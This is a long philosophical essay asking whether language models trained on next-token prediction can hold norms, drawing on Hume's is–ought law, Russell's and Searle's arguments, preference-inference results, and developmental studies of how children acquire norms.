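Small children are a problem for the view that holding any norm requires being answerable to others. Most people would say that the three-year-old who is miserable because she took someone's turn already holds some norms. But she would defend herself poorly, and if she breaks a neighbour's vase, her parents apologise and pay for it, much as the library answers for its chatbot.

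One reply is that adults treat children as answerable a little before they are. They ask a toddler why she hit her brother, suggest an answer, and accept a mumbled "sorry" as an apology, and over some years she learns to answer for herself. So people become answerable gradually, with a lot of help. This weakens the argument against language models, since people already correct them and ask for their reasons in much the same way. The main difference is that a telling-off may still affect the child next week, whereas a correction usually doesn't change the model's weights.

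The other reply is to give up the claim that holding norms requires being answerable to others. The three-year-old cares about taking turns, and caring is one of the two senses of normative commitment. Brandom's account then describes the other sense, which children grow into. This reply seems more reasonable, and it divides the question about language models into two, one for each sense.

Training could supply some of what the library's chatbot lacks. Prediction already gives a model the language of excuses and apologies. Developers could go further and reward it for giving the same answer in different conversations, keeping its promises or admitting mistakes before anyone notices them. The library could add memory through engineering, without changing the training objective.

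Other things would have to come from people. The library could give the chatbot a permanent role, with a public record of the reservations it promised and whether it kept those promises. Readers could complain about the chatbot itself, and it could defend itself, for example by replying that the reader had asked for Thursday. If it broke several promises, the library could stop letting it reserve books. The library would also have to decide whether one record covered every copy of the model. No training objective could supply any of this, because it consists in what readers and librarians are prepared to do.

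With these arrangements, the chatbot would outwardly meet most of the conditions in Fenoglio's description. But losing its permission might not be a consequence *for the chatbot* in the way that losing a job is for a librarian, who loses her income and probably some pride. If nothing matters to the chatbot, withdrawing its permission is more like switching off a faulty ticket machine, and the chatbot would also need something like Byrnes's social drives to fill the role. The arrangements don't depend, however, on how the model learned to keep its promises. If a base model with a suitable prompt and a memory kept them as reliably as a post-trained assistant, readers would have the same grounds for giving it the role.

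## Does Hume's law apply to a learning process?

Hume's law concerns what follows logically from descriptions, which makes it a weak basis for claims about what training on them can produce. People who claim that prediction yields only descriptions usually start from this law. A base model learns from records of what people wrote, and no number of these records entails that anyone ought to do anything, so they conclude that the model can't get an "ought" out of them. Their point about entailment is nearly right, and logicians can now say exactly how far it holds.

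### Tea and New Zealanders

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published what looked like a refutation of Hume's law, using only elementary logic. Charles Pigden (2025) gives a version of it in his review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*. "The English commonly drink tea" entails that either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because an either–or sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. If this either–or sentence is a moral claim, then a moral claim follows from a purely factual one, which Hume's law forbids.

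"Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ..." If the either–or sentence is a moral claim, then a moral claim follows from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we may use it as a factual premise in a second argument. Together with the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, it entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, an "ought" follows from an "is".

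Most people feel that the first argument is a cheat, since it would be equally valid if it ended "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". In 1989 Pigden developed this intuition into a proof. If a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, the argument stays valid when that word is replaced with any other of the same kind. On this account, moral words can be replaced just as "hedgehog" can. But the proof fails if "ought" is a logical word like "all" or "not", as it is in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

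### Changing only the standards

Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, allows "ought" to be a logical word. She represents a situation as a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways things might be, and marks one as actual. Some worlds count as "superb", meaning roughly that everyone in them does what they ought to. "People ought to queue" is true if people queue in every superb world. Russell then changes only which worlds count as superb. A sentence is normative if some such change can turn it from true to false, and descriptive otherwise.

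Suppose a bus stop has two possible mornings. On the actual one everybody queues, and on the other there is a scrum. If the orderly morning is the only superb world, people ought to queue. If the scrum is the only superb world instead, "people ought to queue" is false, but "everybody queued this morning" is still true. The argument from "everybody queued this morning" to "people ought to queue" is therefore invalid, because its premise can be true while its conclusion is false. Adding any number of reports of what people at the stop do or believe would not make it valid, since those would stay true as well.

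In general, where Γ is a set of descriptive premises and φ is a normative conclusion,

Γ does not entail φ, unless φ stays true in every situation where Γ is true, whichever worlds count as superb.

Suppose that Γ is true in some situation, and that some choice of superb worlds would make φ false. Γ is descriptive, so it stays true under that choice. The premises are then true and the conclusion false, so the argument from Γ to φ is invalid.

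The "unless" clause is there because some inferences from facts to norms seem valid. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, "Jones cannot pay" entails that it is not the case that Jones ought to pay. In Russell's terms, if Jones pays in no possible world, he pays in no superb one. Prior's first argument also falls under the clause, because where tea-drinking is common, the either–or sentence is true on any standards. His second argument is not a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are not descriptive. Once we suppose that tea-drinking is uncommon, the truth of the either–or sentence depends entirely on which worlds are superb.

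The clause is so wide that, for descriptive premises, it holds exactly when the inference is valid. The theorem by itself therefore doesn't exclude any inference that the logic would otherwise allow. It does show that the valid inferences all have conclusions that hold on any standards compatible with the facts. Facts may rule out a duty that nobody could carry out. But Hume's law is true in the sense that, where queueing and pushing in are both possible, no fact entails that people should do one and not the other.

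An earlier version of the theorem, which Russell published with Greg Restall, had no "unless" clause. Peter Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, raised two objections to it. The first was that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", because whatever is true in all possible worlds is true in all the superb ones. The second, which he thought more serious, concerned "Every citizen ought to vote". The earlier version counted a sentence as normative only if, in *every* situation where it was true, a change of standards could make it false. In a country without citizens, "Every citizen ought to vote" is true on any standards, so it didn't count as normative and the law didn't cover it. Russell's later theorem deals with the first objection through the "unless" clause, and with the second by counting a sentence as normative if a change of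 standards would make it false in at least one situation.

Pigden thinks this settles the technical problems, but he warns against reading too much into the result. Russell uses the same method, varying something other than the superb worlds, to prove that premises about the past don't entail conclusions about the future, and that premises about particular things don't entail general conclusions. Nobody infers from this that statements about the future aren't factual. Hume's law therefore doesn't support the idea that moral claims are neither true nor false, or that a deep gulf separates facts from values. It is also compatible with moral facts depending entirely on non-moral ones, because any such dependence would not be a matter of logic.

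### Jones and the five dollars

The best-known attempt to get around Hume's law relies on the meanings of words. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, begins with Jones saying, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." If Jones is awake, speaks English and isn't acting in a play, he promises to pay by saying this. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation. Other things being equal, someone who has placed himself under an obligation is under one, and someone under an obligation ought to meet it. So Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars. Searle claimed that every premise he added was either an observation or true by definition.

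Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, replies that even if Searle's derivation worked, it would not refute the logical thesis. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" works only because of what "bachelor" means, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same logical form and is a bad argument. Searle's steps likewise depend on what "promise" and "obligation" mean, so at most he has shown that definitions can connect facts to duties where logic alone can't.

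It is doubtful that Searle has shown even that. Two early critics, Thomson and Thomson, objected that "other things being equal" conceals a moral judgement. If five dollars would save a destitute relative, perhaps Jones ought to spend it on her, and denying that any such consideration applies requires a judgement about what matters. Searle held that the condition is met unless someone can give a reason against paying. Pigden thinks the objection undermines the example but not the underlying argument, since Searle could still conclude that Jones ought to pay *if* nothing overrides the promise, which is already a substantial moral claim.

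He puts more weight on an objection from R. M. Hare, who compared promising to a game. When Carlsen puts Anand in check, it follows that Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece, but only according to the rules of chess. Similarly, it follows that Jones ought to pay, but only according to the rules of promising. Someone who thinks promising is a bad institution could accept that and still deny that Jones ought to pay.

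Searle had considered a similar objection, in which an anthropologist goes through all five steps but takes the last one to mean only that, according to these people, Jones ought to pay. He answered that the steps also have a literal reading, and that he was defending the literal one. The distinction is useful for thinking about language models. On the anthropologist's reading, a system that only represents the norms of promising could follow the dispute between Nadia and Tom over the atlas and work out correctly who owed what. When Tom says that Nadia ought to bring the book back, he means it literally and isn't reporting a local custom. He and the anthropologist might use the same sentence, so we can't tell from the sentence which of them a model resembles.

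### From sentences to weights

Hume's law applies to arguments, which have premises and conclusions. A training step has neither, so the law doesn't apply to it. The step only moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The old weights aren't claims that something is the case, and the new ones aren't conclusions drawn from them. We can ask whether the update lowered the loss, but not whether it was valid. Similarly, a man who loses his taste for gin after it makes him sick hasn't committed a fallacy, because he hasn't made an argument.

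Hume's law would not show that a network cannot acquire norms through training, even if we treated training as an argument with the corpus as its premises and the trained network's outputs as its conclusions. The same reasoning would imply that a network could never learn to predict text it had not seen, because Russell's barrier between past and future is as firm as the one between "is" and "ought": no collection of old texts entails what a new text will contain. Yet networks do learn to predict unseen text. The two cases differ in that we can check a forecast against what happens but have no comparable way to check a norm. That difference matters a great deal to whether a learner's norms are correct, but much less to whether it can acquire any.

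Hume himself explained by natural causes how people come to have moral attitudes. In a passage that Millgram examines closely in *Hume on Practical Reasoning* (1997), Hume asks the reader to look for the vice in a wilful murder. He says the reader will find motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice, "till you turn your reflexion into your own breast" and notice a feeling of disapproval. He attributes that feeling to the constitution of human nature. So Hume thought that witnessing a murder causes people to disapprove of it, though reasoning about the murder alone would never establish that it was wrong.

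Millgram compares this with Hume's account of cause and effect. Someone who has often seen one kind of event follow another comes to expect the second whenever the first appears. According to Hume, this habit of mind gives people their idea of a necessary connection, which they can't observe in the objects. The habit looks rather like next-token prediction, and it leaves people with an idea that no single observation contained. But Hume explains the feeling about murder by our nature, which makes us react to murder with blame, rather than by repetition. His explanation is closer to what Byrnes says about social drives than to what Leibo and colleagues say about precedent.

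A related objection is that a system trained only to predict can only be predicting, whatever it appears to be doing. In a February 2026 essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander adds that brains themselves learn largely by predicting what the senses will report next, which is disputed. On that view, a child really does learn addition, partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

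He also cites work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task. The network represented the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six-dimensional space, and compared quantities by operations equivalent to rotating such curves. This method would be hard to guess from the formula for the loss. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, agrees that what we train models to do reveals little about how they learn to do it.

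So a predictive objective doesn't prevent a network from containing something that works like caring about a norm, but it doesn't give us much reason to expect this either. A network might predict people who care by caring itself, or it might have elaborate machinery for modelling them without sharing their norms, as a good biographer can understand her subject's religion without believing in it. Alexander's argument is compatible with both possibilities, and we could only decide between them with evidence about particular models.

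A predictor can at least come to follow norms that nobody derived for it, such as standards of evidence. These standards are norms because they concern what people ought to believe. The sun has risen every morning on record, but it doesn't follow logically that anyone ought to expect it to rise tomorrow. That requires a further premise, such as that one ought to be guided by experience. Yet a network that predicts detective stories and laboratory reports well will tend to treat a fingerprint as better evidence than a hunch, and to write stories in which a character notices when an alibi conflicts with the railway timetable. It needn't have started from the premise that one ought to weigh evidence. If Hume's law could stop a predictor from acquiring moral norms, it should also have stopped the network from acquiring standards of evidence.

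The comparison has limits. A model may merely conform to this way of reasoning by default, without holding itself to any standard. Training also favours good reasoning on grounds that don't extend to good conduct. Later events in a report depend partly on what is true, so a network that can work out the truth will often predict the next sentence better, even when some of the people in the report reason badly. Honesty about wallets helps the network only when the people it is predicting are honest.

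### What plays the part of desire

People who cite Hume against prediction sometimes have a different doctrine of his in mind, that reason is the slave of the passions. Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, explains it as the claim that a belief can't produce an action or a new desire without the help of an existing passion. For example, the belief that I will be poor in old age unless I save will make me save only if I care now about what happens to me then. Hume also used this doctrine to argue that moral distinctions don't come from reason, but Pigden stresses that this argument and the one about "is" and "ought" are independent of each other.

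Applied to a language model, the doctrine suggests that the network's probabilities are something like beliefs about what comes next, and so can't make it do anything. This is true of the probabilities alone, since text appears only when a program samples from them. In Hume's theory, as Pigden reconstructs it, whatever combines with a belief to produce action plays the role of a passion. By that standard, the network and the sampling program together have a passion, namely a standing disposition to write what is likely.

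For this purpose, the disposition need not feel like anything or be a desire for anything in particular. Hume thought that many passions are calm and that we know them mainly by their effects. Pigden points out that some passions are tendencies to acquire desires rather than desires themselves. Most people who are kind to children, for example, tend to want good things for whichever child they meet, without having a general project concerning the world's children. A sampled model might be a little like that. When the text is about a man who has pushed into a queue by mistake, the model acquires, for a few sentences, a tendency to send him to the back.

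But the roles are reversed. In Hume's account, passions set the ends and beliefs find ways to reach them. In Pigden's example, someone wants to get to work without increasing his carbon footprint and realises that he could cycle. In sampling, the disposition to write what is likely is the same whether an apology or an insult is likely, so it can't be what makes the man apologise. The probabilities make him apologise, although they were supposed to correspond to beliefs.

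A sampled model doesn't behave as if its only desire were to produce likely text, with every apology a means to that end. A system with that desire would steer towards dull subjects, as janus pointed out, and base models show no general tendency to do so. It seems better to say that the probabilities, which served as estimates during training, take on the role of desires when a program acts on them. If so, sampling adds no moral content of its own, but puts the content that the network learned from the text to a new use.

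Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone can't cause action wouldn't rule out prediction playing the role of desire in an artificial network, because the doctrine is about people. Pigden takes it as a claim about how the human mind is built. Hume could hardly have meant that the idea of belief alone causing action was incoherent, since he thought it conceivable that anything might cause anything. Finding out whether prediction can play this role therefore requires studying networks.

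Hume's "sensible knave" is a more useful comparison. The knave considers honesty a good general rule but takes advantage of every exception, and Hume admitted that he had no argument that would satisfy such a man. The knave looks for exceptions because he wants things that honesty sometimes keeps him from getting. A base model has no obvious interest of this kind, so it probably won't look for exceptions itself, though it will readily write a character who does. This may make its honesty steadier than the knave's in texts about honest people. It still falls short of caring about honesty, because caring involves keeping to a norm even when one loses something by it, and it is unclear what would count as a loss to the model.

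### One behaviour, three sets of wants

There is another obstacle to learning norms from a record of what people do, which is that the same behaviour can come from quite different wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a strong version of this. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a value to each action in each situation, and the planner, p, turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a man always goes to the back of the queue. At least three accounts of him fit perfectly:

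| Kind of agent | Value of going to the back | Value of pushing in | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Goes to the back |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Goes to the back |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes to the back whatever the values | Goes to the back |

The second man hates queueing and is perfectly bad at getting what he wants. In symbols, if −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then

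p(R) = (−p)(−R)

so reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour as it was. Watching the man for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

We cannot work out which reward function a person has by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so the rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally simple. The indifferent account is simpler than any believable description of a human being, which would have to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An AI that tried to serve people's wants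 on this basis would be taking a large risk, because whatever it did, there would be some reward function on which it fell short by at least half as much as the worst possible policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is–ought problem. In both cases, the conclusion requires a premise that the observations don't contain. But what a man wants is a fact about him, and even a complete account of his wants would leave open whether he ought to act on them. Their result is better described as a limit on inferring what people want from their behaviour. People make such inferences every day and usually agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Even a crude assumption, such as that people mostly do things that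 get them what they want, would rule out the anti-rational queuer.

A system that only imitates doesn't need to choose among the three accounts. In all three the man goes to the back of the queue, and the system copies that. The result is therefore not a problem for a base model that continues familiar stories about familiar queues. It becomes a problem when the model has to extend the behaviour to a new case. Armstrong and Mindermann list new environments among the situations in which researchers often prefer learning a reward function to copying behaviour.

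Suppose a bakery replaces its queue with an app that lets customers secretly pay to move up the list. Two women always went to the back of the old queue, one because she thought taking turns was fair and the other because she dreaded dirty looks. The first will probably refuse to pay, but the second may well pay, since nobody will see. A model that had learned only from their behaviour in the old queue could not determine which of them to follow, because they behaved identically. An actual corpus contains much more, including complaints about paid fast lanes at airports and the reasons people give for complaining. These complaints are also behaviour, and they too have more than one possible explanation, but they are very informative if we make the ordinary assumption that people often mean what they say.

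Queloz thinks that what one has learned about values is especially hard to extend to new cases. Truths about geography support each other. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a model could in principle fill a gap or correct an error using the rest of what it has learned. A detective can likewise expose witnesses who have agreed on a lie, because their story will eventually contradict something he has established. Queloz argues that truths about values fit together much less well. Fairness and kindness can conflict, and knowing how people judged a thousand such conflicts may not settle the next one.

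If he is right, a model has weaker grounds for its view of the bakery's app than for what it infers about a missing fact on a map. The same is true of people, who can queue together for years and still disagree about whether it is acceptable to pay for a better place. A person with a normative commitment has something that makes her take a side in the new case, such as a dislike of unfairness or a need to justify herself to the others in the shop. The text may have given the model something that has the same effect. Neither Hume's law nor the underdetermination result rules this out.

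### When the model calls something wrong

Hume's law does block one inference that people are often tempted to make, which is to conclude that something is wrong from a language model's answer that it is. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 didn't define their moral terms. They list eleven in which researchers said they were doing descriptive or applied ethics but produced models that output moral judgements on new cases. The most widely discussed of these models was Delphi (2021). Its makers wanted a model of descriptive ethics, which studies what people think is right, but critics objected that its answers were verdicts about what is right.

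Russell's method shows why the inference fails. Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.97 as the next word after "Keeping a lost wallet is". That report about the model stays true however we change the standards, but the judgment "Keeping a lost wallet is wrong" does not, so the report doesn't entail the judgment. The same would hold if the probability were 1, or if the model were a post-trained assistant that gave the answer in its own voice. Taken as a prediction, the probability supports a claim about what people tend to write in texts of this kind. A model trained on the newspapers of the town where servants must wait until every householder has been served would call a servant rude for stepping forward, and that would accurately predict local opinion.

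People can still ask a model for moral advice, just as they might ask an aunt. Her opinion doesn't entail a moral conclusion either, but they trust it because they also believe that she is usually right about such things. Someone who believed the same of a model could reasonably conclude from its answer that keeping the wallet is probably wrong. But this extra premise is itself normative, because its truth depends on what is in fact wrong. Vida and colleagues recommend that researchers base their systems on explicit ethical theories, while acknowledging that no such theory is universally accepted. A theory would supply a normative premise and make it easier to see, but the researchers who chose it would still have to defend it on grounds other than the model's own predictions.

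## How people come to hold norms: the evidence

By age three, children readily infer what everyone should do from what someone does. This inference is invalid under Hume's law, but adults make milder versions of it too. Experiments on when people make this inference help show whether watching others is enough to make someone hold a norm. Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests it is, but Byrnes thinks people also need a social motive.

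### Correcting a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught made-up games to 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German-speaking homes. In one game, "daxing", the player pushes a block across a board with a bat until it falls into a gutter. The adult demonstrating the game also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult had shown both actions as equally good options, and Max said only that he would show the child something before tilting the board in the same way.

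The three-year-olds often objected when Max's action was a mistake, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!", and rarely when it wasn't. The two-year-olds showed a similar difference only if the researchers also counted plain commands like "Take the stick!" In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds all learned the game. Max said either that he would dax or that he would rather build something, and then built with the blocks in both cases. The children protested far more when he had said he would dax, so they weren't simply objecting to an action they disliked.

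By Hart's standard, these children treated daxing as a rule rather than a habit, because they criticised the player who departed from it. They clearly represented the norm. Answering for a norm involves both holding others to it and accepting correction oneself, and the experiment tested only the first. It also showed little about whether the children cared about the norm, since they gave up nothing by telling off a puppet.

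Both views can explain the protests. Leibo and colleagues could say that the children had often seen adults correct mistakes and did what people usually do. Byrnes could say that children enjoy siding with an adult they like. *Young children enforce social norms* (2012) gives an explanation closer to Byrnes's, in which children enforce norms because they identify with their group and want to help it.

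The basic result seems fairly solid. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) review similar findings from later experiments, but many of these came from the same circle of researchers, so they are weaker support than independent replications would be. It is less clear what the protests mean. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much they can reveal about children's understanding of norms. A child who expected Max to use the bat might just dislike the surprise. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules of a game define the game, whereas social norms don't define the activities they govern. Tilting the board isn't daxing, but someone who pushes into a queue is still using the queue and has wronged the people behind him.

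### One action, seen once

In the daxing experiments, the adult told the children which action was the mistake. Two other studies removed such hints to test whether observation alone is enough for children to infer a norm. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) dropped the normative language. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an adult performed an action with nothing in speech or manner to suggest that a norm applied. Three-year-olds still inferred one, and some enforced it when others "broke" it. Schmidt and colleagues call children of this age "promiscuous normativists".

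This is the best evidence that children can come to represent and enforce a norm without anyone teaching it or showing disapproval. It is a slight problem for the prediction view, because one action is very little precedent. A defender could reply that a three-year-old has spent thousands of hours with adults whose deliberate actions usually turned out to be how things are done, so she has learned to treat even one such action as good evidence of how things are done. Heyes gives this reply some support by pointing out that adults constantly "leak" their attitudes through emotional behaviour and casual remarks about what others do, so children may have much more to learn from than the experiment provides.

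The social-drive view also doesn't explain how a child recognizes that a stranger's action reflects a norm rather than a whim. A wish to fit in would explain why she wants to follow a norm once she has inferred it, but not how she infers it. Both views still need to explain how children interpret what they see.

*Norms emerge through iterated learning*, a 2025 paper, describes a similar tendency in how people interpret instructions. "Don't approach rattlesnakes" is advice, while "Don't hit your brother" states a rule. A learner who hears "Don't dax!" can't tell which it is. If learners tend to hear a rule, they will think daxing is forbidden and may pass the instruction on, turning advice into a prohibition that nobody intended. This suggests how a norm's content could arise without anyone first disapproving of the act, but it doesn't explain why learners would obey the norm.

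### Hibbles, Glerks and silent dogs

Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017), in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, told children aged four to thirteen, and some adults, about two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks. The groups differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. When the children then met a Hibble who ate the kind of berries that Glerks usually eat, they disapproved, though older children did so less. Heyes reports that in a version about music, children explained their disapproval with phrases like "that's not allowed", even though nobody had told them that anything was forbidden.

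*Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* describes a study of adults and children of the same ages in mainland China. The study found the same tendency, with some differences from the American results.

The children were not Hibbles and had never met one, so it is hard to see whose approval they could have wanted. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* makes a purely social explanation even less likely. In its studies, 747 people (adults and children aged four to nine) judged members of invented groups and invented animal species. The children said it was wrong even for an animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind.

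The "should" in these judgements may therefore come partly from how people think about categories. It doesn't come from frequency alone. Most people feel that something is wrong with a dog that never barks, but not with a dog that has no collar, even where nearly every dog wears one. A model could pick up this difference by predicting what people say about dogs, but not by learning only how often each feature occurs.

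A child can also judge that a Hibble has eaten the wrong berries without holding a norm, since the child may represent a standard for Hibbles without having any reason to follow it. Children don't always follow a majority even when they notice one. *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood* (Zhao, Baron and Hamlin, 2016) found that children between two and five became more sensitive to what most people do as they got older, but in some contexts preferred to learn from the person who did something different.

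### Pizza, roses and television

Adults also have a weak tendency to think that what is common is right. Tworek and Cimpian (2016) attribute this to how people explain customs. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think first of the roses' beauty, because facts about a thing itself come to mind more easily than facts about its history. The custom then seems inevitable, which makes it easier to think it good. Someone who thinks instead of the flower trade, which needed a flower it could import in bulk in February, is less likely to conclude that the custom is good.

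They tested this in five studies with 629 adults and children. In the first, 122 adults read factual reports about common behaviour, such as that 94% of Americans eat pizza, and rated whether things should be that way. Those who preferred explanations that appeal to the nature of things tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.30. Among 80 children aged four to seven, the same correlation was 0.45.

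Two further studies tested whether changing people's explanations would change their judgements. In one, 267 adults first completed a questionnaire, which for about half of them included strongly worded historical explanations of customs, such as that paper is rectangular only by accident. When later asked to rate whether common behaviour was as it should be, this group averaged 5.45 out of 9, compared with 5.78 in the control group. In the other study, 48 children heard, for example, either that brides wear white because white is bright or that a queen once did and others copied her. Their "ought" scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74 after explanations like the first and 0.66 after explanations like the second.

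The effects are small, and even the control group's average was less than one point above the middle of the scale. A preregistered study with 168 adults successfully replicated one of the studies, but the link did not appear in another study where common and uncommon behaviour differed less sharply. The results are therefore moderately firm evidence that explanations matter, and weaker evidence that people routinely get an "ought" from an "is".

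Neither view predicted this. The children heard about the same custom whichever explanation they got, and nobody's approval of it changed, so neither precedent alone nor approval can explain the difference. Leibo and colleagues could say that the explanation became part of the text that each child's network continued. That is possible, but the same reply would fit almost any result. The answers are also weak evidence of commitment, because a person can think it good that Americans eat pizza without minding if her neighbour doesn't.

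Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), studied the opposite influence, that of what people think is ideal on what they think is normal. They asked 92 adults about twenty quantities. About a third of them gave the average amount, a third the ideal and a third the normal. For hours of television a day, the mean answers were 4.0 (average), 2.3 (ideal) and 3.0 (normal). For lies told in a week, they were about 24, 3 and 8. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for fourteen of the twenty quantities. Three of the six exceptions persisted when the study was repeated with more people, so "normal" can't just be a mixture of the average and the ideal.

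To test how people learn what counts as normal, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar". About 300 adults saw a hundred stagnars of different lengths for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. Some participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, and others to show an average one. Both the average length and the best length affected what people called normal. Answers about the average did not shift towards the best length, so people had not simply misremembered the lengths.

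The stagnar experiment shows that people combine facts and values into one idea, which they may then use without separating the two. This requires no social drive, since nobody minds how long a stagnar is. People's everyday remarks about what is "normal" would therefore convey values to any person or model that learned from them. But the experiment examines how people represent standards, and a tool's grade for hunting isn't a norm that the tool could break. Researchers have since put comparable questions to language models.

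### When people settle on a convention

Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang (2026) examined how people learn a convention from each other. *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can’t Copy* (Levitt, 2026) describes their main game. Groups of 24, 48 or 96 people saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name as their partners, without talking to each other. Players earned a reward for matching, and the groups settled on one name within 20 to 30 rounds. The researchers also planted dissenters who insisted on another name, and these dissenters could overturn the convention once they made up a quarter of the group.

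The researchers explain this with the tolerance principle, a formula that Yang developed for how children learn grammar. It says that a learner will adopt a rule covering N cases if the number of exceptions, e, is small enough:

e ≤ N / ln N

Suppose a player has met 20 partners, of whom 14 chose "Anna" and 6 chose "Mary". The limit on exceptions is 20/ln 20, or about 6.7, so the player adopts "Anna" as a rule and uses it from then on. With 100 partners and the same 70:30 split, there would be 30 exceptions and a limit of about 21.7, so the player would keep varying between the names. A next-token predictor would instead learn to give "Anna" a probability of 0.7 in both cases.

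According to Penn Today, the principle correctly predicted nearly nine in ten of the players' choices. A model in which players copy their latest partner predicted about eight in ten, and a model in which they choose the most frequent name predicted about six in ten. Results from a second game, in which players had to predict whether someone would choose red or blue, also favoured the principle.

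So people seem not to learn conventions by simple copying or counting. Levitt reports that Guilbeault sees such sudden leaps as a difference between people and machines. But the experiments compared people with formulas for learning, not with a language model, and a large network can compute a threshold if that helps it predict. Sampling at a low temperature can also make a model settle on the most likely name. The result counts against the crudest version of the prediction view but does little to challenge the version held by Leibo and colleagues.

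The players showed little beyond conformity by default. Matching earned them a reward, so even a person without social drives would have had a reason to learn the convention. The game gave them no reason to think that saying "Mary" was wrong.

### What people give up for a norm

Better evidence of caring comes from cases where people lose something by following or enforcing a norm. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, a 2021 study, identified each child's preference, then tested whether the child would switch to another person's choice. Children switched more often when they heard the choice described as a norm than when they heard it described as that person's preference. They gave up only their own preference, but they would have given up less by correcting a puppet.

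Heyes reviews experiments in which people give up something of their own to punish others. Six-year-olds do this to punish someone who divided things unfairly between two other people. Adults do it in games even when the offender will never know about the punishment, so it can't change the offender's behaviour. Outside such games, however, people rarely give anything up to punish a stranger for wronging someone else when no one is watching. Heyes suspects that players in the laboratory punish partly to please or impress the experimenter.

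If she is right, these games exaggerate how much people care about fairness, but they also show how much people want approval, as Byrnes would expect. Heyes cites brain studies that fit this. When adults judge faces or music and then learn that others agreed with them, the brain's reward system responds, and disagreement activates areas that process punishment. These responses would be hard to explain if people treated agreement only as information. But the studies don't show that the responses are innate, since adults have had many years to learn that agreeing with others brings rewards. Heyes takes the findings as evidence that people learn norms through ordinary reinforcement.

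### Knowing what is wrong without minding

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include callousness, little guilt or empathy, and antisocial behaviour. People with psychopathy have grown up hearing the same moral talk as everyone else, so studying them can help test whether learning to predict moral talk is enough to produce a commitment to moral norms.

In 2010, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, to delinquents without psychopathy, and to healthy people. All three groups thought it less permissible to harm someone by physical contact than without it, even when the harm would bring a greater benefit. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. The dilemmas tested only whether psychopaths know right from wrong, since judging an imaginary case requires no sacrifice. The claim that they do not care rests on how they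 behave outside the study.

An influential earlier study by Blair suggested that psychopaths' moral knowledge is itself defective. As *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* summarises it, psychiatric patients with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, whereas wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only where people object. In 2012, Aharoni and others gave offenders a similar task but told them that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores.

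*Psychopaths and blame* argues that this hint made the task easier. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the answers, which the paper calls unsurprising because an intelligent person can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words. A base model does roughly the same thing, and it can evidently help a person a great deal. But participants who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale did worse, perhaps because they had to rely on their own reactions where the pattern in others' language was not enough.

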